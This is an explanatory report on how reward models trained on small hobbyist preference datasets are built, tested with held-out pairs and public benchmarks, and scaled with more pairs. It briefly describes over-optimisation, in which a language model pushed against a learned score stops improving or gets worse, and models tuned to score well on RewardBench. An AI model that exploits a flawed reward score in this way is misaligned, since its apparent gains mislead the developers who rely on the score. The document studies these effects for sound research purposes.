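# How reward models fail when trained on small hobbyist preference datasets

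## What a reward model learns from preference pairs

A reward model is a neural network that reads a prompt and a response and returns a score, which should be higher for responses that people like better. Developers use reward models to steer language models, the programs that write text by predicting one word or word fragment after another. Good prediction makes a language model fluent, but a fluent answer can still be useless, and nobody can write a formula for usefulness. People can, though, compare two responses and pick the one they prefer. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert says one of the main reasons the method works is that both people and machines can tell a good answer from a bad one far more easily than they can produce a good one. A reward model learns from many such choices to score text that nobody has judged.

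A preference pair is a prompt with two responses, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. The marks are relative, so, as Lambert points out, both responses may be wrong and the chosen one only less so. A small preference dataset has roughly 100 to 10,000 pairs. A hobbyist dataset is one that a single person or a few volunteers gather without professional annotation procedures.

### One pair, from text to weight change

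Most builders start from a pretrained language model, which has already learned from a large body of text. Its last layer turns the network's internal state into a prediction of the next word. The builder removes that layer and attaches a scalar head, a single linear layer that reduces the internal state to one number. *CRISP* (2026), which trained reward models on networks of 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters to judge cultural propriety, is typical of the smaller end. The network computes a list of numbers at every position in the text, and the head reads only the list at the last position, where the network has taken in everything before it:

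score = w · h + b

Here h is that list, w holds the head's weights, and b is a constant. The head starts with random weights, so its first scores are arbitrary.

Suppose a prompt asks how to get candle wax out of a tablecloth. The annotator chose a response with three workable steps and rejected one that recommends a hot wash and nothing else. The network runs once on each and returns 1.2 for the chosen response and 0.4 for the rejected one. The chosen score minus the rejected score is the margin, in this case 0.8. To compare a margin with a label, training needs a probability, and the Bradley–Terry model supplies one. It dates from 1952, and its classic use is ranking sports teams from the results of their matches. It takes the probability of preferring one response to be the logistic function of the difference in scores:

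P = 1 / (1 + e^(−margin)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.8)) ≈ 0.69

Training tries to reduce the loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of that probability, here −ln 0.69 ≈ 0.37. A computer calculates how a tiny change in each weight would alter the loss, then moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. The chosen response should then score a little higher relative to the rejected one than before.

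How hard a pair pulls on the weights depends on the margin. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives the multiplier as one minus P, and describes it as largest where the two scores are close. By the same formula, a pair that the model scores the wrong way round pulls harder still:

| Margin | Probability P | Loss | Multiplier (1 − P) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2.0 | 0.12 | 2.13 | 0.88 |
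| −0.8 | 0.31 | 1.17 | 0.69 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| 3.0 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Training adjusts the model most on pairs that it ranks differently from the label or cannot separate. This is efficient when the labels are right, but when an annotator clicks the wrong button, the mistaken label affects the model more than the correct labels around it.

A reward model's weights change once per batch of pairs. *CRISP* used batches of 32 and went through its data twice, which would give about 60 weight changes for a dataset of 1,000 pairs. Long training is rare at any scale. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), which built its reward model on a 72-billion-parameter network, tried longer schedules and found that a single pass worked best. *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* (2026) stopped after two passes to lower the risk of brittle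 reward patterns. A hobbyist cannot make up for having too few pairs simply by training on the same ones more times.

The simplest measure of success is pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the chosen response scores higher. Guessing gives 50%. Pairwise accuracy is most informative when measured on held-out pairs, which the builder uses only for testing.

### Why only differences count

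Adding 100 to both scores in the example leaves the margin at 0.8, so the probability, the loss and the weight changes stay the same. This is also true of adding any amount that depends only on the prompt, provided both responses answer that prompt. A score of 1.2 therefore has no meaning by itself, and nothing in the loss implies that a response scoring 1.2 on one prompt is better than a response scoring 0.9 on another.

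*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts preference datasets with sport, where each team plays many matches. Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors vote between the answers of competing language models, had likewise ranked 130 models from more than 1.7 million comparisons, over 26,000 per model on average. In a preference dataset, each response is usually compared only once, so N responses yield N/2 comparisons, far too few to estimate a separate value for every response. The method still works because the network scores features of the text, so it can score a response that has never been compared with anything if that response shares features with those in the training pairs. With a frozen network and a linear head, as Sun and colleagues note, training reduces to logistic regression on the difference between two sets of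 features. The model can thus learn only which features went with the chosen responses. If helpful responses in a small dataset also happen to be the long ones, the model cannot determine from the labels alone whether the annotator cared about helpfulness or length.

In the interpretation that Sun and colleagues describe, the formula also assumes that every response has a fixed true value, that each annotator adds a personal bias, and that the differences between those biases follow a logistic distribution across the population of annotators. A hobbyist dataset may have only one annotator. The same formula still follows if the randomness comes from the comparison instead of the choice of annotator, but the 0.69 then estimates how reliably that person would repeat the choice rather than how many people would agree with it.

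### What the score is for

The simpler use of the score is best-of-N, which leaves the language model unchanged. The language model generates N responses to a prompt, say 16, the reward model scores them, and the program keeps the one with the highest score.

In reinforcement learning, the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. A reward model trained on a few thousand human choices can produce millions of scores this way. Most versions also penalize the language model for straying from the original model. In the ideal result under this penalty, the new probability of a response is proportional to its old probability times e^(β × score), where β sets how strongly the score counts (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from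 Pretraining*).

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only has to put responses in the right order, since any rescaling that keeps the order leaves the same response on top. This holds exactly for best-of-N. In penalised reinforcement learning, the size of the gaps between scores also matters, because doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. Both methods select for high scores on text that no annotator has seen, where a weak reward model is most likely to be wrong. Optimising the score far enough can cause over-optimisation, in which real quality stops rising or falls.

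### What the network brings before the first pair

Sixty weight updates could not teach an untrained network to read, so almost everything a small reward model can do depends on features learned in pretraining. Researchers test for these features with a linear probe, which is a linear layer fitted to the internal states of a frozen network. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) reports that pretrained models already encode enough preference information for a probe to label more pairs when human labels are scarce. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) reports strong reward models for captioned images, built from frozen networks using only a linear head and altered captions.

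The preference signal can also be weak. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) fitted a probe to a 2.6-billion-parameter model using 32,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, a large public set of human choices between assistant replies. The probe picked the preferred reply in 61.5% of 8,000 held-out pairs. That is clearly better than chance, but poor given that the training set was several times larger than most hobbyists will ever have. Fine-tuning the whole network, as *CRISP* did, lets the features change too, but the same few pairs must then determine many more weights.

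A reward model inherits values as well as abilities from its pretrained base model. Christian and colleagues describe two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data but from different base models. For the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" the one built on Google's Gemma gave its top scores to variants of "Love", and the one built on Meta's Llama to variants of "Freedom". The pattern held across ten leading reward models and a vocabulary of value-laden words, and it also appeared in the base models before any preference training. The difference persisted when the team trained its own reward models with identical settings and varied the source and quantity of the data, including one source of about 77,000 pairs. A hobbyist dataset of a thousand pairs on a narrow topic is unlikely to remove it, so a hobbyist who picks a base model also picks a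 set of values that the labels may not change.

### A hobbyist project

Hobbyists lack the resources used in professional data collection. Lambert describes a process with vendors, long instruction documents full of corner cases, and weekly deliveries over about six weeks, with a substantial share of the early batches likely to be discarded. A contract of around $500,000 is considered one of the smaller ones. Many new teams use another model for labelling instead of collecting human data.

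At the other end is one person with a graphics card, such as the writer Gwern Branwen, who kept an unusually full record of his project in *GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation*. OpenAI had released code for learning from human choices in 2019 and described its writing style tasks as sample efficient, at 5,000 human samples. Between November 2019 and January 2020, Branwen applied the code to folk tunes that a small GPT-2 model wrote in a text notation. He listened to about ten seconds of each of two tunes and picked the better one, entering a tie as one win for each. He could concentrate well enough to rate about 200 pairs an hour at most. He recorded 7,429 hand-rated pairs (an overcount, because of the ties) and spent more than 40 hours listening. A script added about 18,000 more labels by rejecting tunes that would not convert to audio or that contained known bad patterns.

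The tuning did not work. In a blind test against the original model, Branwen preferred the tuned model's tunes in 93 of 210 comparisons, a result that chance could produce if the two were equally good. Branwen mainly suspects that the reward model had learned too little from too few ratings, but lists other possible causes, and a single failed run cannot show which were responsible. Nobody had searched for a good learning rate. The scripted labels outnumbered the human ones by more than two to one and may have taught the network to spot syntax errors instead of dull music. The two tunes in a pair also had nothing in common, whereas OpenAI compared continuations of the same opening, so that each choice isolated a smaller difference. Theory gives this last explanation less support, since Sun and colleagues find no inherent advantage in comparing only responses to the same prompt.

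In a second public example, *reward-model-from-scratch*, narinzar added a scalar head to DistilBERT, a small and fairly old text network, and trained it on 1,158 pairs. The model reached 100% pairwise accuracy on 289 held-out pairs. A rule, rather than a person, had labeled the pairs by marking the longer and more polite response as chosen. narinzar says that this rule is fully learnable at this scale and that accuracy would be lower on real preferences. A thousand pairs can therefore be plenty when the labels follow a simple property of the text, though Branwen's 7,429 may have been too few to learn one listener's taste.

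Hobbyists get the responses in their datasets from different sources. Branwen sampled them from the model to be improved, which Lambert recommends because models differ in their habits of phrasing. Hugging Face's *Low Code Large Language Model Alignment* (2024) walks readers through importing a public dataset of 40,000 pairs, filtering it in a labelling interface and starting training from a form. *Made a Python failure dataset for DPO/RLHF* describes running a home graphics card around the clock to generate programs, and keeping about 2,000 that failed automatic tests as rejected examples. The beginner's app in *Shape model behavior* unlocks training after only four votes, with a warning that four pairs cannot define a broad preference. The last three examples supply data for methods such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), which train the language model on the pairs without a separate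 reward model, so they show what hobbyist data look like but not how a reward model trained on such data behaves.

### Where the evidence comes from

Few researchers study hobbyist datasets directly, so most evidence about them comes from substitutes, most often subsets of a large dataset. For example, an experimenter might train one model on 1,000 pairs drawn from a set of 77,000, train another on 5,000, and test both on the same held-out pairs. This isolates the effect of the number of pairs very well. But a random subset keeps the large dataset's many annotators, many topics, and whatever quality control the collectors applied. A thousand pairs made by one hobbyist have none of these, so results from subsets will tend to overstate how well reward models trained on hobbyist data perform.

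Other experiments take their labels from a gold reward model, a large reward model that stands in for human judgement. The experimenter can then produce any number of labels, corrupt a known share of them, and check whether responses that score highly under a small reward model also score highly under the gold model. That last check is slow and expensive with human judges. However, a gold model's labels lack the inconsistencies that arise when people tire or change their minds, and they may be easier than a person's labels for a network of similar design to imitate.

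Datasets that were small from the start are closest to the hobbyist's case. Besides Branwen's, Bhatia (2026) describes one in *Post-training an LLM with human data*, written for Prolific, a company that recruits paid participants. In that project, 250 people spent an average of 11 minutes each judging 1,000 pairs, with five votes per pair. The total was about 46 hours, not much more than Branwen spent alone. Branwen judged seven times as many pairs, but five votes per pair let the Prolific project measure agreement, which Branwen's single opinions could not. The project kept only pairs with at least four matching votes and then used DPO. Accounts like these include real labels and real mistakes, but they usually cover just one training run, with no second run that differs only in dataset size.

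## How reward models are tested, and what the tests miss

The easiest way to test a reward model is to measure its pairwise accuracy on held-out pairs from the hobbyist's own dataset. This measures what the hobbyist cares about, on the hobbyist's prompts, but a small dataset has few pairs to spare for testing.

### Sampling error

Held-out pairs are a sample of all the comparisons that the annotator might have made, and a different sample would have given a different accuracy. The standard error is the typical size of that difference:

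standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

Here p is the accuracy and n the number of held-out pairs. About 95% of the time, the measured accuracy lies within 1.96 standard errors of the true one. For a model with an accuracy of 70%:

| Held-out pairs | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.5 points | 70% ± 13 points |
| 200 | 3.2 points | 70% ± 6 points |
| 1,000 | 1.4 points | 70% ± 3 points |

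Halving the error takes four times as many pairs. On a test of 50 pairs, a model that guesses will score 64% or more about one time in 30. A test of that size can reveal a complete failure, but it cannot distinguish a model that is right 65% of the time from one that is right 75% of the time. Public tests are larger. *CLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that one model scored 54.9% on RewardBench, a benchmark described below, with an interval of 52.7% to 57.0%.

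Two models are easier to compare when they are tested on the same pairs, because only the pairs on which they disagree affect the gap between their scores. Suppose they disagree on 30 of 200 pairs, and the first model is right on 20 of those and the second on 10. The first leads by 5 points, with a standard error of about √30 / 200, or 2.7 points. The standard error would be about 4.6 points if each model were tested on its own 200 pairs, but even with shared pairs, the 5-point lead could be luck.

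The reward model that narinzar trained made no mistakes on 289 held-out pairs, so its true error rate is probably below about 1%. But a rule had labeled both the training and test pairs, so the test could not show whether people would agree with the model.

### Leakage and lucky checkpoints

Suppose an annotator ranks five responses to the candle-wax prompt from best to worst, which gives ten pairs. If the software then picks 20% of all pairs at random for testing, nearly every test pair will come from a prompt that also has pairs in the training set. The model may be trained on two pairs in which the response with three workable steps is preferred. If a third pair with that response is in the test set, the model can get it right just by recognising the response. This problem is called leakage, and it makes the measured accuracy too high because remembering responses from training won't help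 the model on a new prompt.

The remedy is to split the dataset by prompt, so that all pairs from one prompt land on the same side. Holding out a fifth of a thousand pairs from 100 such prompts leaves only 20 prompts for testing, and their 200 pairs carry less information than 200 pairs from 200 prompts would. The formula for the standard error assumes independent pairs, so it gives too narrow an interval here. Branwen's way of recording ties, as one win for each tune, can make the measured accuracy too low. If one copy lands in the training set and the other in the test set, a model that learns the first will get the second wrong.

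Leakage also occurs in professionally built datasets. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) reports that the developers of Skywork-Reward, a widely used series of open reward models, removed 4,957 pairs from a training set of roughly 80,000 because the pairs overlapped with prompts in RewardBench. A hobbyist who adds public pairs to a small dataset can import the same overlap without noticing.

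Choosing among models creates another bias. Training software usually saves several checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at different moments, and it is natural to keep the one with the best held-out accuracy. If ten models all have a true accuracy of 65% and each is tested on 50 pairs, the best of them will score about 75% on average, purely by luck. With 1,000 test pairs, the best would score about 67%. Checkpoints from a single run share many of their mistakes, so the real bias is smaller than in this example, but it always inflates the chosen checkpoint's expected score.

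The usual protection is to choose a model using one set of pairs and report its accuracy on another. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) chose checkpoints by their accuracy on pairs that people had verified, and kept a separate human-labelled set as a sanity check that they never used to guide the process. A dataset of 300 pairs is hardly large enough for both sets. Its owner can instead fix the settings in advance and train five times, holding out a different fifth of the prompts each time, so that every pair is tested once. Reward models this small train quickly enough to make that practical.

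### RewardBench and RewardBench 2

Public benchmarks avoid the shortage of test pairs, but they test for someone else's idea of a good response. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research institute, released the first version of its benchmark, *RewardBench*, in March 2024. It measures pairwise accuracy in four categories: chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning. According to the *RewardBench* paper, some of the comparisons include a response with a subtle but checkable flaw, such as a bug in a program or a false statement.

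Leading models soon came close to the maximum. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, built a harder successor on which they score about 20 points lower. It has 1,865 prompts. About 70% come from unreleased conversations between real users and chatbots, which lowers the risk that a reward model has already trained on them. The items fall into six categories:

| Category | Prompts | What makes the chosen response better |
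|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | It is accurate, in the view of two language models that had to agree |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | It obeys an added rule, such as avoiding the letter u, that a program can check |
| Maths | 183 | It reaches the right answer, which a person checked |
| Safety | 450 | It handles a harmful request properly, often by refusing |
| Focus | 495 | It answers the prompt, while the others answer a slightly altered version |
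| Ties | 102 | It is one of several right answers, all of which should beat every wrong one |

The test design controls for some obvious confounds. For example, all four responses in each instruction-following item come from the same language model. If they came from different models, the choice might be between a fluent response that broke the rule and a clumsy one that obeyed it, and reasonable people could prefer either.

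Outside the Ties category, each RewardBench 2 item has one chosen response and three rejected ones, and the reward model must score the chosen one above all three. Guessing gives 25%, so scores are not comparable with pairwise accuracy. In *CLM-as-a-Judge*, one model scored 35.1% in the four-way format and 59.3% when the researchers split the same benchmark into pairs. For a hobbyist whose model gets 60% on held-out pairs, a much lower score on RewardBench 2 is no cause for alarm. The four-way format also suits studies of calibration, such as *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026).

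The Ties category has its own scoring, because a prompt such as "Name a color of the rainbow" has seven right answers. Ai2 combines two requirements. Every right answer must score higher than every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers must be larger than the gap between the highest and lowest right answers. Suppose a reward model gives red 2.4, green 1.9, blue 1.2 and the wrong answer brown 1.0. It meets the first requirement but fails the second, because the gap between red and blue is 1.2, while the gap between blue and brown is only 0.2. In reinforcement learning, this reward model would push a language model towards always saying red. If brown scored −1.0, the reward model would meet both requirements.

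The overall score is the plain average of the six categories, so the 102 Ties prompts count as much as the 495 Focus prompts. Sampling error is again a problem in the small categories. A model that gets 40% of the 160 instruction-following items right has a 95% interval of about ±8 points, which is larger than many of the gaps between adjacent models on the public ranking.

### Other benchmarks and current scores

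Other public benchmarks differ mainly in who or what decides which response is better. RM-Bench has 1,327 prompts in chat, maths, code and safety. According to *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026), it tests for two weaknesses that RewardBench rarely exposes, which are missing small errors in content and favouring a polished style. It pairs right and wrong answers in different styles to produce easy, normal and hard scores, and the wrong answer looks more polished in the hard pairs. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that PPE (Preference Proxy Evaluations) has one part with 16,038 human choices and another that tests correctness, using 2,555 prompts with 32 responses each. RMB uses a language model's judgements as labels, and JudgeBench uses difficult questions with correct answers.

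The table gives the scores Liu and colleagues report for their best Skywork-Reward-V2 model, which has 8 billion parameters and was trained on about 40 million pairs.

| Benchmark | Source of the labels | Score |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | Mostly checkable differences in quality | 97.8 |
| RewardBench 2 | Checkable differences, one right answer in four | 86.5 |
| RM-Bench | Inserted errors, with varied style | 96.0 |
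| PPE, human preference | Votes by visitors to Chatbot Arena | 79.8 |
| PPE, correctness | Answers and tests from five existing benchmarks | 87.2 |
| RMB | A language model's judgement | 89.3 |
| JudgeBench | Correct answers to hard questions | 83.4 |

In September 2026, *Patterning in Practice* (2026) still listed 96.0 as the highest average in its RM-Bench comparison. But a high score no longer requires a trained reward model. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026) had general-purpose language models write a checklist for each prompt and score responses against it, and used short programs to check rules such as length limits. This system used no human preference labels and scored 85.1 on RewardBench 2. The best trained reward model in their comparison, a Skywork model just below the one in the table, scored 84.1.

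A high score on one benchmark does not guarantee a high score on another. *Skill-RM* (2026) lists two 32-billion-parameter models that score within two points of each other on RewardBench 2 (71.0 and 70.1) and RM-Bench (83.9 and 85.4), but 20 points apart on JudgeBench (56.1 and 76.0).

Liu and colleagues looked for this pattern across 31 open reward models. As scores on RewardBench rose from about 80 to above 90, scores on newer benchmarks sometimes rose, fell or stayed the same. One 27-billion-parameter model scored 95.0 on RewardBench and averaged 71.0 over seven benchmarks, while a 0.6-billion-parameter model scored 85.2 on RewardBench and averaged 70.9. Of the top 20 models on RewardBench, 16 shared a base model or very similar training data, so much of the apparent progress may have come from refining one approach to score well on RewardBench.

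Malik and colleagues, by contrast, found correlations between 0.89 and 0.98 when they compared the same kinds of benchmark. The choice of models explains much of the disagreement. They used 17 reward models of their own, including some they had deliberately spoiled by training on swapped labels, and any sensible benchmark will rank a spoiled model below a sound one. Agreement is weaker among models that are all fairly good and whose developers may have tuned them towards RewardBench. A hobbyist can therefore trust a very low score more than a high one.

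### Do the scores predict results?

There is good evidence that reward models with higher benchmark scores select better responses in best-of-N. Malik and colleagues had a language model write 16 responses to each prompt from seven standard tests of maths, coding, factual knowledge and other skills. For each of 113 reward models, they then graded the responses it scored highest. The correlation between a reward model's score on RewardBench 2 and the quality of those responses was 0.87. Two features of the experiment made a strong correlation more likely. The reward models ranged from poor to excellent, and the researchers chose a fairly weak language model because stronger ones wrote too many correct responses for the reward model's choice to matter.

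The results were different for reinforcement learning. The same team used each of 17 reward models separately to train the language model Tulu 3 8B SFT with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning method. Before this training, the language model averaged 54.1 on nine standard tests.

| Reward models | Number | Score on RewardBench 2 | Language model's average after PPO |
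|---|---|---|---|
| Same family as the language model, same mix of prompts | 9 | 49.8 to 68.5 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| As above, but very poor | 3 | 6.1 to 41.4 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
| Different family or different prompts | 5 | 65.8 to 72.6 | 54.5 to 58.5 |

Malik and colleagues call a reward model "on-policy" when its starting network comes from the same line of models as the language model being trained, and "off-policy" otherwise. The nine sound on-policy models differed by almost 19 points on RewardBench 2, yet training with them led to nearly the same result. The best result, 60.7, came from a reward model that scored only 55.5 on the benchmark. The off-policy models scored higher on the benchmark but led to worse results in training. The one with the highest benchmark score, 72.6, produced the best picks of all 17 reward models in best-of-N, but training with it left the language model at 54.5,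 almost where it had started.

Even a small mismatch was enough. Three of the five models in the last row started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which shares its original base with Tulu 3 8B. The other two started from Tulu itself but were trained only on pairs with a different set of prompts. A plausible explanation is that PPO keeps changing what the language model writes, and a reward model with the same origins makes fewer mistakes on the new text. The experiment does not establish this, and it covers just one language model and reward models trained on far more pairs than a hobbyist has. Malik and colleagues advise people to copy the recipe of a high-scoring reward model, using their own base model and prompts, instead of downloading the finished model. Hobbyists already follow the part about the base model and prompts if they train a reward model from the language model they want to improve,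 on prompts like those they will use later.

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, found an even weaker link between a reward model's accuracy and the improvement in language models trained with it. They trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models and measured the improvement with a gold reward model. The correlation stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 predicted the improvement much less well than accuracy on pairs built from the training prompts. This is the most direct evidence that a hobbyist's own held-out pairs are more useful than a public benchmark, though the gold model's labels are more consistent than a person's.

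Their theory suggests why the link is weak. Pairwise accuracy counts every wrongly ordered pair equally, but some errors harm reinforcement learning more than others. Confusing two bad responses does little harm if both score below the language model's current average, because training pushes the model away from both. An error on a response that the language model almost never writes also matters little. Some errors even help. If a mediocre response is common and an excellent one is rare, training can stall on the mediocre one, and a reward model that wrongly gives it a low score prevents this. Shang and colleagues used this theory to design an accuracy measure that ignores the harmless errors. It usually predicted improvement better than plain accuracy, but its link with improvement also stayed below 0.4.

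*R-Align* (2026) reports a similar finding for reward models that write a critique before giving a verdict. The correlation between their accuracy on one set of human choices and the results of training with them was 0.366. When the researchers counted a verdict as correct only if its reasons were also sound, the correlation rose to 0.947. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports flawed critiques behind 20% to 30% of correct verdicts. A reward model with a scalar head gives no reasons to check, so the hobbyist has to look for bad ones indirectly, for example by changing the length of a response and scoring it again.

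All these correlations also have sampling error. With 13 reward models, a measured correlation of 0.4 is compatible with a true value from about −0.2 to 0.8. The studies consistently find that accuracy is a poor predictor of reinforcement learning results among reasonably good models, but none of them measure the relationship precisely.

### General benchmarks and one person's taste

No public benchmark covers anything like Branwen's folk tunes, but most hobbyists work with ordinary prose, where the case for a general benchmark is stronger. One person's preferences overlap with other people's, since hardly anyone wants false statements or answers to a different question. A benchmark also includes faults that may never occur in a few hundred personal pairs, and its thousands of items give a more precise measurement than 50 held-out pairs could.

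*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) measured how much personal and universal preferences overlap. It used 2,830 questions from different people, each with a list of what that person wanted from an answer. A language model wrote one response that followed the list and one that avoided it. General reward models given no information about the person still scored the right response higher in most cases. The best system tested, a large general-purpose language model, chose correctly 75.9% of the time in its best subject area. Ma and colleagues attribute this to the overlap, but part of it may come from how they made the pairs. Human raters gave the rejected responses between 4.3 and 4.6 out of 5 for general helpfulness, against about 4.9 for the chosen ones, so a model could sometimes pick the right response without considering the person's preferences.

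The same results show that general quality only partly predicts personal choices. The best system got about a quarter of these choices wrong, and larger reward models were not consistently better. Skywork-Reward-V2 with 8 billion parameters, which scores 96.4 on RewardBench, got between 67% and 72% right on this test. A 1-billion-parameter model from the same series was 4 to 5 points less accurate in two of the three subject areas, but almost 4 points more accurate in the third.

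Additional training on personal preferences did not help either. A Bradley–Terry reward model that Ma and colleagues fine-tuned on such data got only 58% to 61% right, less than most of the general models did. But the training pairs came from another dataset and other people, and the benchmark has just one question per person, so the model could not learn the individual tastes that the benchmark tests. The result therefore does not show that a hobbyist's own pairs would fail in the same way.

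Ma and colleagues also argue that their benchmark predicts training results better than earlier personal benchmarks do. Across six reward models, the rank correlations were 0.26 for best-of-N and 0.37 for PPO. With so few models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 before luck is an unlikely explanation. The narrow 95% intervals that the team points to are for each model's accuracy, not the correlation across the six. They are about ±3 points, with 767 to 1,074 pairs per subject area.

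The strongest argument against relying on a general benchmark is that its designers deliberately left out taste. Malik and colleagues chose items with right and wrong answers to avoid prescribing subjective preferences, and left debatable categories out of the safety items. Weng and colleagues' system scored 85.1 without any human preference labels, so a model can do well on the benchmark without learning a particular person's preferences. Scores can also drop on specialist subjects. An earlier Skywork model that scored 93.1 on RewardBench got 67.0 on *LegalRewardBench* (2026), a benchmark for legal questions. In VentureBeat's *Your AI models are failing in production*, Lambert, who worked on both versions of RewardBench, calls performance very subjective and recommends judging a model on the dimensions that matter to its user.

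Held-out pairs, even if there are few of them, should therefore be the test of whether a reward model has learned one person's taste. A general benchmark is more useful for detecting damage. A hobbyist who fine-tunes an existing reward model can run RewardBench 2 before and after, and a clear drop in Factuality or Focus would suggest that training on the new pairs has made the model miss errors it used to detect. A drop in Safety is harder to interpret, because a horror writer may have good reason to prefer responses that are marked wrong in the benchmark. Someone who attaches a new scalar head to a language model has no earlier score for comparison. The nearest substitute is the score of a second reward model with the same base and settings, trained on an equal number of general-purpose pairs.

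## How accuracy changes with the number of pairs

More pairs usually make a reward model more accurate, but each extra pair helps less than the one before. Researchers therefore often report the gain in pairwise accuracy each time the dataset doubles, such as from 1,000 pairs to 2,000 or from 2,000 to 4,000. At Branwen's top speed of 200 pairs an hour, the first of these doublings takes five hours of labelling and the second takes ten. Most published measurements come from datasets of tens of thousands of pairs, and few come from datasets small enough for one person to label.

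### The 2,000-pair threshold

The best-known warning against very small datasets comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which mainly studied what happens when a language model is optimised against a learned score, but also varied the amount of training data. A gold reward model with 6 billion parameters labelled 100,000 pairs of responses to general instructions, always marking the response with the higher gold score as chosen. The team kept 10% of the pairs for testing and trained reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, all with GPT-3's architecture, on varying amounts of the rest.

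With fewer than about 2,000 pairs, the loss on held-out pairs was barely better than guessing for networks of every size. Above that threshold, every model improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster. Larger networks did not cross the threshold with much less data than small ones. Gao and colleagues note that this contradicted some other findings inside OpenAI and may be a quirk of their set-up.

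A small dataset fills few batches, so a reward model trained on it gets few weight updates. To test whether this was the obstacle, rather than the number of pairs, the team trained for four passes over the same pairs. The extra passes did not change the quality of the responses the reward model selected, as measured by the gold reward model. One pass through four times as many pairs raised it substantially.

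A model can be more accurate than chance even when its loss is near chance. Guessing gives a loss of 0.693. A model that is right 60% of the time, and always gives its choice a probability of 60%, has a loss of 0.673, which looks almost the same on a graph. The small models may therefore have learned a little. They had not learned enough to be useful, since the responses selected with their help were hardly better.

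The labels in this experiment followed one fixed rule without random mistakes. A person is less consistent, so a hobbyist might need more than 2,000 pairs. But hobbyists now start from much better pretrained networks than those of 2022, and this matters more than the inconsistency in their labels.

### Gains per doubling in larger datasets

Early projects with human labels reported modest gains from adding pairs. In OpenAI's work on summarising Reddit posts, accuracy rose by about 1.1% with each doubling of the number of pairs, up to 65,000. For WebGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained to answer questions using a web browser, accuracy rose by about 1.8% per doubling.

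These rates depend heavily on the dataset. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, trained reward models on subsets of four public datasets, which ranged from about 30,000 to 200,000 pairs:

- HH-RLHF, with human choices between assistant replies
- UltraFeedback, with labels from a language model
- a set of votes from Chatbot Arena
- SafeRLHF, which concentrates on safety

The experiments used four base networks with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. Accuracy on held-out pairs from the same dataset rose with the number of training pairs in every case. SafeRLHF gave the largest average gains, between 2.4% and 4.7% per doubling of the number of pairs, depending on the network. The 7-billion-parameter networks gained less from each doubling than the small ones.

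Shen and colleagues also measured how much of each dataset a model needs to reach 95% of the accuracy it gets from the whole. It needed at least half of SafeRLHF but only 10% to 25% of HH-RLHF. They conclude that SafeRLHF has less redundancy. But half of SafeRLHF's 30,000 pairs is 15,000, which is about a tenth of HH-RLHF, so the datasets differ less in the number of pairs needed than in the percentage. The 95% threshold is also low, since if the full dataset gives an accuracy of 70%, a model needs only 66.5% to meet it.

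On RewardBench, by contrast, adding pairs did not raise the score for most datasets and categories, and sometimes lowered it. The source of the pairs mattered more than their number. UltraFeedback scored highest in the chat category at every size, HH-RLHF in reasoning and SafeRLHF in safety. In one comparison, 10,000 pairs from SafeRLHF beat 140,000 from HH-RLHF. The paper does not specify the category for this result, but it is probably safety, where the SafeRLHF pairs were closer to the test. A few thousand pairs on the right subject may therefore serve a hobbyist better than a far larger general set.

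If accuracy also rises by 2% per doubling at small sizes, going from 1,000 pairs to 8,000 would add about 6% and take 35 more hours of labelling at Branwen's speed. The dataset's owner would struggle to see the benefit of any single doubling, because a test on 200 held-out pairs has a standard error of about 3 points, which is larger than the expected gain.

### A curve that starts below 600 pairs

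A more recent paper, *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim et al., 2025), covers almost exactly the range of dataset sizes hobbyists use. It proposes a new training method, described below, and compares it with ordinary Bradley–Terry training on subsets of the MultiPref dataset, in which 227 people judged 10,461 pairs. Each pair has four opinions, two from people with a graduate degree in the subject and two from ordinary crowdworkers. The team removed very long texts, set aside 2,000 pairs for testing, and picked one of each pair's four opinions at random as the training label. They also dropped ties, which made up about 26% of the opinions. That left roughly 5,800 training pairs, a tenth of which is about 580.

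Training adjusted all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a network with 8 billion parameters. The team repeated every run 30 times with different random splits. The table gives the averages for ordinary training, with pair counts estimated from the share of ties.

| Training pairs | Held-out accuracy, two passes | Held-out accuracy, three passes | RewardBench 2, two passes | RewardBench 2, three passes |
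|---|---|---|---|---|
| 580 | 71.8 | 71.0 | 29.9 | 33.2 |
| 1,160 | 73.5 | 71.9 | 32.9 | 37.7 |
| 1,730 | 73.6 | 71.6 | 36.8 | 40.8 |
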